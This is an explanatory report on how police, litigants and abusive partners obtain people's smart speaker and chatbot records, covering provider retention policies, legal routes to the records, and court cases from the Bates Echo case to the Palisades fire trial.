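# Forced access to AI assistant records: police, courts and abusive partners

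## What do AI assistants record, and who can demand the records?

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant or Apple's Siri, answers spoken requests, usually through a smart speaker or a phone. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok, holds a running conversation, mostly typed. The two are becoming harder to distinguish because Amazon and Google now put chatbot technology into their speakers. Both run mostly on the computers of the company that operates them (the provider), which keeps audio, transcripts, prompts, replies, uploaded files, notes about the user and account data. This report calls these the user's assistant records.

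A detective may want a user's AI assistant records for evidence of a crime, an opponent in a lawsuit for an admission, and an abusive partner for a sign that the user plans to leave. Forced access means getting these records against the user's will, through a legal order or through pressure or spying at home. How much anyone can get that way depends first on what the provider kept.

### A request to a smart speaker

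An Amazon Echo speaker listens for its wake word, usually "Alexa", by comparing sounds with an acoustic pattern on the device. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, it does not store or send audio until it finds a match. Then a blue light comes on and the speaker streams audio to Amazon's servers, including the fraction of a second before the wake word. The servers check for the wake word again with more computing power and end the stream if they do not find it. Otherwise they turn the speech into text and send back an answer. Amazon saves the audio, transcript and answer in the account's history, and its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* explains how to play and read them in the Alexa app.

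The name "Alex", or someone saying "Alexa" on television, can set off the detector by mistake. If the second check misses the error too, a piece of private conversation is saved in the history. *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020) tested popular speakers in the US and Britain with two rounds of 134 hours of television. It reported cases of 0.95 false activations an hour, and on some devices a tenth of the false activations lasted ten seconds or more. Because these figures are six years old and come from television audio rather than household conversation, they are better evidence that accidental recordings happen than of how often they happen now. Not every false activation leaves a record with the provider. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of 11 speakers, separated the activations that stayed on the device from those that also reached the cloud.

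Alexa+, the newer version of Amazon's Alexa, adds another way to record people by accident. It turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people keep talking to it without repeating the wake word. Amazon warns that the system may then treat a remark meant for someone else in the room as a request.

Users have sued over accidental recording. In January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million to smartphone users who accused it of recording private conversations after Google Assistant wrongly detected its wake words, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing, and the deal still needed a judge's approval then. Apple had reached a similar $95 million settlement in December 2024.

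How long Amazon keeps a recording depends on the customer's settings. In 2019 Amazon told US Senator Chris Coons that it kept recordings and transcripts until the customer deleted them, according to TechRadar's *Amazon Alexa stores voice recordings for as long as it likes*. Customers can now choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, or tell Amazon not to save recordings at all. If they choose not to save recordings, Amazon deletes the audio once it has processed the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last request in that chat. The transcript shows what someone asked, but not whose voice asked it. Some Echo owners used to be able to keep their recordings from leaving the device. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Amazon was withdrawing that setting on March 28, 2025.

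Even after a user deletes their Alexa history, Amazon may keep shopping lists, reminders, notes, product searches and a log of what Alexa did in response to requests. Outside developers whose add-on "skills" handled a request also keep their own data. Alexa+ users cannot delete their history by voice, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, so they have to use the app or website.

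### A conversation with a chatbot

Suppose a woman uploads her lease to ChatGPT and asks how to get out of it early. Her prompt and the file go to OpenAI's servers, and the exchange appears in her history on every device where she has signed in. The records are mostly in her account, not on her laptop. OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?* confirms that files uploaded through the Mac app are stored in the cloud. ChatGPT may also put a separate copy of the lease in her file library. If she has left on memory, which carries facts about a user into later conversations, ChatGPT may save a note that she wants to move out by spring.

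If she deletes the chat, it disappears from her history at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The library copy of the lease stays until she deletes that too. So does the note about moving out, because OpenAI stores saved memories apart from chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that users should delete both the memory and the chat it came from to remove a fact, and that the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Backups can hold a deleted library file for up to 30 more days, according to OpenAI's guidance for business customers.

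She could have used a temporary chat, which leaves no entry in the history and creates no memories. But OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* states that the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and that the chat can draw on existing memories unless the user picks the "unpersonalized" version before the first message. If she uses a customised chatbot that passes data to an outside service, that service may keep it for longer.

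The other large providers follow the same pattern with different numbers, shown in the table below. The table draws on Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*; Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Use incognito chats* for Claude; and, for Grok, a 2025 consumer FAQ from xAI, the oldest of these sources. All of the companies reserve the right to keep data longer for legal reasons, and most also reserve it for security reasons.

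| Assistant | Ordinary history | Temporary or private mode | What can outlast deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexa (Amazon) | Until the user deletes it, or 3 or 18 months if the user chooses | None; "don't save recordings" leaves transcripts for 30 days | Lists, notes, action logs, feedback |
| Gemini for Home speakers (Google) | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or no limit on request | Guest Mode deletes activity automatically | Data in other Google services |
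| Gemini chatbot (Google) | 18 months by default; same options | 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers read: up to 3 years |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Saved files, saved memories, de-identified chats |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | 30 days | Training copies without names: up to 5 years; chats flagged as rule-breaking: up to 2 years |
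| Grok (xAI) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | De-identified chats |

In the last column, Google's reviewed chats and Anthropic's training copies matter less than Anthropic's flagged chats. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, and Anthropic removes identifying details from its training copies, so an investigator who starts from a person's name should have trouble finding either. Anthropic keeps the flagged chats because its automated systems classified them as breaking its rules, and some of them are presumably the conversations police most want to see.

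A court can override any of these periods with a preservation order, which requires a company or person to keep data that would otherwise be deleted. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court for the Southern District of New York, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would normally have deleted. The order came in the copyright litigation that includes the New York Times's case against the company. A district judge upheld it, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) recounts. For a time, many chats that users deleted disappeared from their screens but were kept by OpenAI. The company told users that deletion still took 30 days "unless we are required to retain it".

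Business customers used to be able to arrange for none of their data to be retained, but that option has narrowed. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs for 30 days on its most capable models, even for organisations with zero-retention arrangements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks only show up across many requests. Records can also hold far more than a user knowingly sent. In one test, Grok Build, a coding tool from xAI (now SpaceXAI), uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs the company, promised to delete everything users had uploaded up to then.

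### Content, account data and the trouble with chats

The law treats the content of a record differently from the account data. Content is what the user said, typed or uploaded, and the assistant's replies. Account data is information about the user and their use of the service, typically a name, an email address, payment details, and the times and internet addresses of sign-ins. Account data might show that someone opened ChatGPT at two in the morning, but not that she asked about a lease.

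Chatbot records can also reveal more than a list of web searches. A search is usually a few words, so a reader has to guess the reason for it. In a chat, people explain the reason because a fuller explanation gets a better answer. They add background, correct misunderstandings, paste in letters and ask what to do next. Colorado Lawyer notes that people now confide in chatbots about everything "from travel planning to psychiatric advice", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has observed users treating ChatGPT like a therapist or life coach. The assistant's memory feature then condenses months of these chats into a profile that a stranger could read in a minute.

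Google says Gemini can also collect the user's contacts, call and message logs, screen content, search history and information from connected apps, depending on permissions and settings. So a chat record may include some of the user's search history.

A fuller record is still easy to misread. People write fiction with chatbots, ask on behalf of friends and try out ideas they would never act on. On a shared account, the person asking may not be the account holder.

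### Where the copies sit and how people reach them

The main copy of the records is on the provider's servers, but the app on the user's phone or computer also displays the history. Sun's *Alexa* describes an Arkansas murder investigation that began in 2015, in which Amazon told the court that the recordings were on its servers and not on the suspect's Echo. It also said that police could have found any stored recordings through the Alexa app on his phone, if he had the app.

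The third place is a shared account, where more than one person can open the same server copy. Google warns that when a home speaker does not recognise a voice, it may store that person's requests in the device owner's account, where the owner can read them but not play the audio. A guest can prevent this by asking the speaker for Guest Mode first. Notes that someone asks Alexa+ to remember may be available to anyone who uses the device. Workplace accounts raise a similar problem, since account owners on Claude's business plans can export their staff's chats, including incognito ones.

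Police and litigants have several formal ways to get these copies. A warrant is a judge's permission to search, granted on evidence that the search will probably turn up proof of a crime. A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony. It usually requires less justification than a warrant and no judge's approval beforehand. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other its relevant documents.

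Under its policy for US government requests, OpenAI releases account data in response to a subpoena, court order or warrant, but releases content only for a warrant or its equivalent (OpenAI, 2026). The request has to identify the account and the period it covers. OpenAI may disclose data without legal process in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. It notifies the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when notice could put someone in danger. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have their contract with an Irish company, so Irish authorities need an order from an Irish judge, and most other governments have to go through diplomatic channels.

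In a civil lawsuit, a litigant normally requests chat records from the other party rather than the AI provider. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that limits what providers may disclose, probably bars them from handing over chats in response to a civil subpoena. But a party must produce whatever is in their "possession, custody, or control", and Colorado Lawyer argues that someone who can log in and download a chat history has control of it.

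| Route | Provider's servers | User's phone or computer | Shared account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warrant | Content and account data | Police seize and search the device | May sweep in other people's requests |
| Subpoena | Account data, for government agencies | Orders the holder to produce documents | Orders the account holder to produce documents |
| Discovery | Indirect: the user downloads the history | The user hands over relevant copies | Each party hands over what they control |
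| Consent | The user tells the provider to release the records | The user unlocks the device | The account holder opens the history |
| Partner at home | Only by signing in as the user | Reads the app on an unlocked device | Reads the history as an ordinary user |

Whether these attempts succeed often depends on timing. If police learn of a temporary Gemini chat a week later, the 72-hour retention period has passed and they will probably get nothing with a warrant. Investigators who act early can send a preservation request, which doesn't need a judge's approval. OpenAI then keeps the data for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, and for another 90 if they ask again.

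Consent can make the legal dispute moot. In the Arkansas case, Amazon had complied with a preservation request and supplied subscriber details, but it was fighting the warrant for the recordings when the suspect agreed to their release.

A partner who knows the password can read the records without any of this paperwork. No judge reviews the reasons, and no company lawyer limits the request to certain dates. OpenAI's promise to notify users covers government demands, so it doesn't apply when a partner reads the chats on an open laptop.

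## What did police get from smart speakers?

Police in Arkansas waited about 15 months for recordings from James Bates's Echo. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against him eight months after Amazon released the recordings. This order of events suggests that the recordings barely mattered to the case, although some news reports made them sound central.

### The death of Victor Collins

On November 21, 2015, Bates had three friends over to his house in Bentonville to watch football. One left at 11 p.m. Bates and the other two, Victor Collins and Owen McDonald, moved to the outdoor hot tub and drank beer and vodka. Bates told police that he went to bed at 1 a.m. while both men were still in the tub, and that he found Collins dead in the morning. McDonald told them he had left at 12:30. The two accounts conflict, so a time-stamped recording could have been useful. McDonald's account had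 some support. A nurse had called 911 about a man she saw outside and went back to pick him up because of the cold, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Amazon objects to turning over device data in Bentonville murder case*.

There were also signs of a fight. Collins seemed to have a black eye, Bates had bruises and scratches, and someone appeared to have sprayed the patio with water. Court documents listed strangulation as the cause of death and drowning as a secondary cause. Police arrested Bates in February 2016.

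By then police were already trying to get the Echo data. They had found the speaker in the kitchen in December 2015 and obtained a warrant for audio, transcripts and other text records from the 48 hours around the death. Courthouse News Service reported that prosecutors claimed the speaker had been streaming music through the house and onto the back patio that night. Amazon gave police Bates's subscriber information and purchase history but withheld the recordings and transcripts, according to EFF, an American digital rights group.

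A few months later, police got a second warrant, for the Echo and two phones. They extracted data from the Echo and one phone but could not get past the encryption on the other. Because the audio was on Amazon's servers, the encrypted phone mattered more than the Echo, but only if Bates had the Alexa app. Roberts (2017) wrote in *Amazon Argues Free Speech in Alexa Murder Case* that Bates had not installed the app, while the ABA Journal's *Alexa's responses to customers are protected by the First Amendment* left the question open.

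In December 2016 the state told Amazon that it planned to enforce the first warrant. On February 17, 2017, Amazon asked the court to quash (cancel) the warrant. The court scheduled a hearing for March 8, but Bates agreed to release the recordings and the hearing never took place. Amazon then handed over the recordings.

On November 29, 2017, Judge Brad Karren dismissed the charges at prosecutor Nathan Smith's request. Smith said his office had found nothing incriminating in the Echo data, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Charges dropped in hot tub death*. The case was difficult for him because several people had been at the house, Collins and others had been very drunk, and the evidence could not rule out everyone except Bates. Bates's lawyer, Kathleen Zellner, said the case "fell apart on the medical evidence". The police department disagreed with the dismissal and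 wanted a jury to hear the case.

Prosecutors charged Bates more than a year before Amazon released any recordings. Their motion to drop the charges did not mention Echo evidence, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge orders Amazon to provide Echo recordings in double homicide case*. The headline of GBH's *Arkansas prosecutors drop murder case that hinged on evidence from Amazon Echo* (2017) is therefore hard to defend.

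The recordings did not publicly clear Bates either. He sued the police in 2019, alleging that they had plotted to frame him, and later withdrew the suit. Collins's widow won a wrongful-death case against Bates by default because he had not responded within 30 days. He was appealing that ruling when the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Federal lawsuit dismissed in Bates case* reported on it. None of these proceedings reached a trial where a jury could have heard the Echo recordings.

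### Amazon's First Amendment argument

Amazon's argument for withholding the recordings could have wider consequences than any other part of the Bates case. It relied on the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech, which courts have read to cover receiving information as well as speaking.

Amazon argued that people have a right to ask Alexa for books, music and news without the government finding out. It also argued that Alexa's replies may contain expressive material the user asked for, such as a podcast. Amazon said the replies are its own speech too, because it decides what to include in them, much as a search engine decides how to rank its results.

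Amazon argued that if all of this is protected speech, an ordinary warrant is not enough. It said police should have to show a compelling need for the recordings and a sufficient link between them and the crime, and a judge should then review the recordings before police receive them. Amazon did not claim that police could never have the data, or that the Echo itself had constitutional rights, as some early reports said.

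The claim about users' requests is the strongest part of the argument. A request for an audiobook about an illness can reveal as much as a library record. Amazon also had a precedent from 2010, when, as Roberts recounts, it persuaded a court that it should not have to give North Carolina tax collectors its customers' purchase histories. But that dispute was about what many customers had bought, while the Arkansas warrant covered one household for 48 hours in a homicide investigation. Amazon had already given police Bates's purchase history, the kind of record it had protected in 2010.

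The free speech argument applies least well to the recordings police most hoped to find, those with the sound of a struggle. If the Echo had switched on by mistake while two men were shouting, the recording would have contained no request for a book and perhaps no reply from Alexa. Such a recording is still very private because it comes from inside a home, but that is a matter for the rules on searches more than for free speech.

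Having a judge review the recordings first would help with this problem. The judge could withhold the requests for music and give police the recordings of shouting. Reviewing two days of recordings from one household would probably not take long.

Smith objected that there cannot be zones of life that police may not enter, according to VICE News. Amazon's test would not have created such a zone, but it could have had nearly the same effect. Police rarely know beforehand whether anyone said the wake word during a crime, so they would struggle to show a strong link between the recordings and the crime. In Bates's case, they could point to the music on the patio, which suggested that someone had used the speaker but not that it had recorded anything relevant.

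Because Bates consented, the Arkansas court never ruled on Amazon's motion. The motion set no precedent, but other companies could borrow its detailed argument.

### Three later cases

In January 2017 someone stabbed Christine Sullivan and Jenna Pellegrini to death at a house in Farmington, New Hampshire. Police found an Amazon Echo in the kitchen, where they thought the killer had attacked Sullivan. Prosecutors charged Timothy Verrill and believed Amazon's servers held recordings of the attack and the removal of Sullivan's body, according to WBUR's *Investigators Of Fatal N.H. Stabbing Can Examine Amazon Echo Recordings, Judge Rules* (2018).

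In November 2018 Judge Steven Houran ordered Amazon to release any recordings from January 27 to 29, 2017. He found probable cause to believe they existed and contained evidence of the crimes. The passage quoted in the Daily Herald's *Police think Alexa may have witnessed a double slaying* gives no reason to think anyone had said the wake word. Amazon responded that it would not release anything without a valid and properly served demand, and that it objected to overbroad demands.

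The public does not know what, if anything, Amazon eventually produced. Verrill's first trial ended in a mistrial in October 2019, after state police failed to disclose a large amount of evidence to the defence. Hicks (2022) recounted that failure at length for the New Hampshire Supreme Court in *State v. Verrill*, but did not mention the Echo in his statement of the facts. A jury convicted Verrill of two counts of second-degree murder on April 9, 2024, and the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Statement on Guilty Verdicts in Verrill Double-Murder Trial* (2024) does not mention the speaker either. Prosecutors with audio of the killing would have had every reason to make it the centre of their case, though these omissions do not prove that the recordings were useless.

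Police did have useful evidence from the house's security cameras, which had filmed Verrill arriving. A police sergeant testified that Verrill tried to cover three of the cameras before shutting the system down. Unlike the Echo, the cameras did not need a wake word to start recording.

In the Florida case, Silvia Galva died in July 2019 in the Hallandale Beach apartment she shared with her boyfriend, Adam Crespo, after the blade of a spear used as a bedpost pierced her chest. Crespo told police that she had grabbed the spear as he pulled her off the bed, and that it had snapped while he was looking away. No one else was in the bedroom, so a recording might have shown whether he was telling the truth.

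A month later police obtained a warrant for everything two Echo devices had recorded on July 11 and 12. Olmeda reported in *Fla. police obtain Amazon Alexa recordings in death case* that Amazon turned over multiple recordings, though nobody involved would say what was on them. Crespo's lawyer, Christopher O'Toole, wanted the recordings too. He told ABC News (*Audio from Amazon Echo Dot could sway investigation into woman killed*, 2019) that he would ordinarily object to them as an invasion of privacy but expected these to support his client.

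The recordings gave neither side what it hoped for. Budimlich's *Adam Crespo* relays a South Florida Sun Sentinel report that none of them were useful to the prosecution. Jurors instead heard the couple arguing in a cellphone video made shortly before Galva died. In it, Crespo repeatedly told her to leave and then said "I can shoot you", according to TooFab (2025). Prosecutors also relied on medical testimony that only deliberate force could have caused the wound, and on Crespo's changing explanations. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder in August 2025, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison that October, according to Law&Crime's *Man who killed his girlfriend with a spear* (2025).

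Speaker recordings were more useful in Swansea, Wales. On October 22, 2022, Daniel White kicked open his wife Angie's locked bedroom door, strangled her and cut her throat. Detectives found that Amazon's cloud had stored voice commands from both of them at the time of the murder, according to Hardy's *Wife killer jailed for life with help of Alexa*. In one, White told the speaker to stop. Investigators used the recordings to piece together how he had killed her, according to BBC News' *Daniel White strangled and slit wife's throat in their home*.

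But the recordings did not identify the killer. Gregory (2023) reported in *Life sentence for man who murdered wife in Swansea* that White phoned the police just before 6 a.m. that day and said he had killed his wife. He later admitted murder, and the court gave him a life sentence with a minimum of 20 years and 10 months. The recordings still mattered because there was no surviving witness. They gave the court a fuller account of Angie White's last minutes that did not depend on her killer's word.

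### How often speaker audio mattered

Speaker audio clearly helped in one of these four cases, where, after a confession, it filled in the sequence of events. It gave prosecutors nothing useful against Bates or Crespo, and there is no public sign that it mattered in Verrill's case.

The four cases that made the news are not a representative sample, because reporters are more likely to hear about a murder warrant that Amazon fights than a burglary warrant that it obeys. Recordings could also have persuaded some suspects to plead guilty, or led police to stop pursuing others, without any publicity. Amazon's published totals of government demands do not list requests for Alexa recordings separately, and even a separate count would not show whether the recordings helped police.

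The poor results are unsurprising because smart speakers record mainly after a wake word. Few people say "Alexa" during an attack, and an accidental activation is unlikely to come at the right moment. Suppose a speaker switched on by mistake 0.95 times an hour, the high rate from the 2020 television tests. The chance of at least one activation during a ten-minute fight would be about one in seven, and the recording would probably last only a few seconds. This is only a rough estimate because television dialogue does not closely resemble a violent argument.

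Police would therefore do better to treat a speaker's history as a log of commands than as a recording of everything said nearby. A command to stop the music at 3 a.m. can show that someone was awake and in the room, and the audio may show who it was. That could help test an alibi or choose between two accounts like Bates's and McDonald's.

The same limits apply to a defendant who hopes the recordings will clear him. If Amazon has no audio from the time of a death, the most likely explanation is that nobody said "Alexa". That is often the case in both accidents and murders, so the missing audio does little to show which one occurred.

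## How have chatbot conversations been used in criminal cases?

A chatbot normally saves whatever its user types, whereas a smart speaker needs a wake word. Police who obtain a chat history therefore nearly always have something to read, but working out what it proves is harder.

### Two harmless prompts in Maine

Agents from Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, had been trying since 2019 to identify a man who seemed to help run at least 15 forums on the dark web, where special software hides people's locations. The forums carried child sexual abuse material and had at least 300,000 users, according to heise's *Precedent*. While chatting with an undercover agent on one of these sites, the man mentioned that he used ChatGPT, then shared some of his prompts and the replies.

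Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* describes two of the man's exchanges with ChatGPT. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. In the other, ChatGPT wrote a comic poem, in Donald Trump's style, about Trump's love of the song "Y.M.C.A." The man pasted the poem into his chat with the agent.

Neither exchange was about child abuse. They were useful because ChatGPT words long replies differently each time, so two people are very unlikely to receive the same poem. If OpenAI could find the account containing the poem, the agents would have identified the forum administrator's account.

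The federal court in Maine issued a warrant to OpenAI and unsealed it in October 2025. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, called it the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. The government demanded the user's other ChatGPT conversations, the names and addresses on the account, and any payment data, according to a passage from Brewster's article quoted in Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. Gizmodo, summarizing the same article, reported that the government asked for no identifying information because agents believed they already knew who the man was, but the direct quotation is better evidence.

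The agents believed they knew who the man was. He had told the undercover agent in their chats that he was too overweight for a military job, that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan. Those details led them to a 36-year-old who had worked at a US air base in Germany, and military recruiters confirmed what he had said about his weight. But many people could fit that description. A ChatGPT account in his name containing the Sherlock Holmes prompt would link him to the forum much more firmly.

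OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet whose contents are not public. Prosecutors charged the man with conspiracy to promote and distribute abuse material. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) names the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*. As with the Echo in Arkansas, the records attracted far more attention than their part in the investigation deserved, because the man had revealed his identity by talking about his life.

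Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and researcher at Stanford, calls this kind of request a reverse prompt warrant, because investigators start with words typed into a chatbot and ask the provider who typed them. She thought this one was narrow enough. It covered only an account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies, so it was unlikely to expose someone unconnected to the crime. A demand for everyone who had searched for a particular street address could identify an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. Whether judges may lawfully approve the broader kind is disputed.

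### Grok prompts as part of the offence

The FBI's January 2026 warrant for Simon Tuck's conversations with Grok was more conventional, because agents already had a suspect's name. They served it on X, the social network in the same corporate group as xAI. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes the FBI's allegations that Tuck secretly filmed a married woman he exercised with and harassed her husband. The alleged harassment included anonymous reports to the husband's employer calling him a child abuser, and a false emergency call that sent police to the couple's home.

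The FBI received prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. It also alleges that Tuck had Grok write a complaint about the husband, which went to the husband's employer.

These records matter even without any inference about state of mind, because the prompts were the instructions that produced the videos, and investigators can compare the complaint in the chat with the one the employer received. But the example prompt in the FBI's affidavit (its sworn statement) describes a blonde woman on a tennis court without naming her. Prosecutors would need the secret filming, or similar evidence, to show whom Tuck had in mind. The allegations were still untested when Court Watch published its article on February 25, 2026.

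### Most chats came from people's own devices

Chats usually reach a courtroom by means other than a warrant to an AI company. A Washington Post survey published on August 27, 2026, found chatbot conversations in at least 12 court cases over two years, including civil lawsuits (Racovsky, 2026, *ChatGPT como testigo*). The Post's reporters worked from public records and local news stories. The real number is probably higher because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026).

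In many of these cases, police or the other side in a lawsuit got the chats by searching the user's own device, according to *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, a companion article by the Post in the Daily Herald. In Missouri, a man let an officer search his phone without a warrant. In Michigan, a defendant's lawyer offered his client's devices as a show of openness. In a few cases, the AI company itself had reported the user.

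A phone search bypasses the provider, so the provider's lawyers get no chance to object. The person holding the phone may be the only one able to refuse, and the Missouri man agreed to the search.

A conversation with Snapchat's AI was key evidence in a 2024 murder trial in Virginia, ABC17 News reports. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity expert and attorney, told the outlet that suspects ask chatbots "very straightforward, very direct questions" because they expect confidentiality. That expectation is risky, since a federal judge in New York held in February 2026 that documents a criminal defendant had made with a public AI tool were not privileged, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026).

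### The Palisades fire

Jonathan Rinderknecht's case shows how differently people can read the same chat history. Early on January 1, 2025, a small fire started on a hillside in Los Angeles. Prosecutors said it smouldered underground for six days until strong winds revived it as the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of homes. Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, had been on the hillside and called 911 to report the first fire.

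Federal investigators in the Palisades Fire case took records from the defendant's phone, email and social media accounts, and from Uber and OpenAI, according to Newsday (2026). The defence says they obtained 40 warrants. California Insider's *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* reports that the records included more than 8,000 interactions with ChatGPT.

Prosecutors had no direct evidence that he lit the fire, so they used the chats mainly as evidence of motive, arguing that he wanted revenge on society. He had complained to ChatGPT about the rich and about climate change, and had asked it "Why am I so angry all the time?" Six months before the fire, he had requested a picture of a burning forest with people fleeing. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026) adds that he repeatedly asked for images of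 wealth inequality featuring mass devastation, and swore at the chatbot when it told him his request was too violent.

All this is fairly good evidence that he was angry and was thinking about fire as an image of social collapse, but much weaker evidence that he would set a fire. His lawyer, Steve Haney, pointed out that investigators had found no searches about arson or the best way to start a fire, and no purchases of fire-starting materials. That argument has some force because he told a chatbot so much about his life, but he wouldn't have needed to do any research to light dry brush.

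Around the time of his 911 calls, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT, "Are you at fault if a fire is lift because of your cigarettes" ("lift" was presumably meant to be "lit"). ChatGPT answered yes and explained why (Paoletto, 2026, *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*). He also made screen recordings of the question and of his emergency calls. Prosecutors, who believed he had used a barbecue lighter, said the recordings showed him trying to mislead investigators by planting an innocent explanation. But a smoker who sees a fire near where he has been standing might ask the same question out of fear.

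The first jury voted 10 to 2 for acquittal, and the federal trial ended in a mistrial on June 26, 2026. Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn’t Guilty* (2026) reports that one juror who voted not guilty said there was "just not enough proof". She told reporters that she talked to ChatGPT all the time, and NPR (2026) quoted her as saying she was angry to hear prosecutors attack the defendant's character "for just being human". Prosecutors who rely on a defendant's chats are likely to face other jurors who have had similar ones.

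A second jury convicted Jonathan Rinderknecht in the Palisades Fire case on November 20, 2026, on one count of destroying property by fire and one of arson affecting property used in interstate commerce. He faces 5 to 40 years in prison, and the court plans to sentence him on March 17, 2027. The chats may have helped convict him, but jurors named his testimony as key evidence, according to Eastman (2026), in *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*.

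The prosecution's case had also changed. Haney said that prosecutors suggested at the retrial that a cigarette could have started the fire, a cause that an investigator's affidavit had earlier ruled out. The cigarette question looks like a cover story if the fire was started with a lighter, but if a cigarette started it, the question could be a sincere one from a man who thought he had just started a fire, perhaps by accident. Only the physical evidence could show which reading is right.

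### When the provider calls the police

Darren Zhou's case in Palm Beach County, Florida, began when OpenAI contacted the FBI about a ChatGPT user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, according to a police affidavit summarised by TechSpot. The FBI alerted local police, who identified the woman and found that Zhou had been sending her anonymous messages since the relationship ended. Police arrested him in May 2026 and charged him with stalking and making electronic threats. He pleaded guilty in August, and the court sentenced him to eight years of probation.

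The chats changed what happened more clearly in this case than in any of the other prosecutions. Without them, police might not have connected the anonymous messages with Zhou, or might have taken the messages less seriously. The messages were just as important to the case, because they showed that he had acted on his anger outside the chat. A man who tells a chatbot that he wants to hurt his ex may only be venting, but he is much harder to excuse if he is also sending her anonymous messages.

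OpenAI's software flags conversations that may involve dangerous behaviour, and staff can review them. The company may go to the police if reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but reviewers can misjudge whether a risk is imminent or credible. OpenAI banned the account of the suspect in the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not report the conversations to the Canadian authorities, and Altman later apologised. With a lower threshold, OpenAI would report more people like Zhou, but also more people who write thrillers or say terrible things when they are upset. OpenAI has not disclosed how often it makes these reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many are mistaken.

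### How often governments ask

OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half, according to Pfefferkorn. In the second half of 2025, the latest period available, it disclosed data from more than 80 accounts, TechSpot reports. That is roughly one account for every ten million weekly ChatGPT users, based on the October 2025 total of about 800 million.

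It is unclear whether disclosures rose or fell. TechSpot describes the 2025 figure as more than four times the total for the same period a year earlier, which implies about 20 accounts at most in late 2024. But heise gives 132 accounts for that period, which would mean that disclosures fell. The two may be counting different things, perhaps chat content in one case and any user data in the other. Either way, disclosures affected only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

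These totals understate how much police read. They exclude demands to Anthropic, Google and xAI because they cover only OpenAI, and they exclude the phone searches, which the Post's survey suggests are common. One account can also hold an enormous amount of material, as Rinderknecht's did.

These figures also exclude information that OpenAI discloses voluntarily or because the law requires it. In the six months of 2024 when it received 71 requests, OpenAI made 31,500 reports of content related to child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports, according to heise. For that kind of crime, the company's own scanning produces far more leads than government demands do.

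### What can a prompt prove?

Suppose a woman dies after falling down the stairs at home. On the family laptop, police find a ChatGPT account that she shared with her husband and their teenage son. It contains the question "Can a doctor tell if someone fell down the stairs or was pushed?"

Her husband may have typed the sentence because he was planning to kill her, or because he had found her body and was terrified that the police would blame him. The son may be writing a detective story, or someone in the family may have just watched a documentary about a similar death. The sentence fits all of these explanations equally well, but a detective who already suspects the husband will probably think of the first one and may not look for the others.

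The timing of the question rules out some explanations. A question asked three weeks before the death cannot have been the husband's reaction to finding the body, but it could still have come from a plan, a story or idle curiosity. If it was asked ten minutes after the fall, before anyone had called an ambulance, curiosity is very hard to believe. Guilt and panic both remain possible, and the delay in calling for help may be more incriminating than the question.

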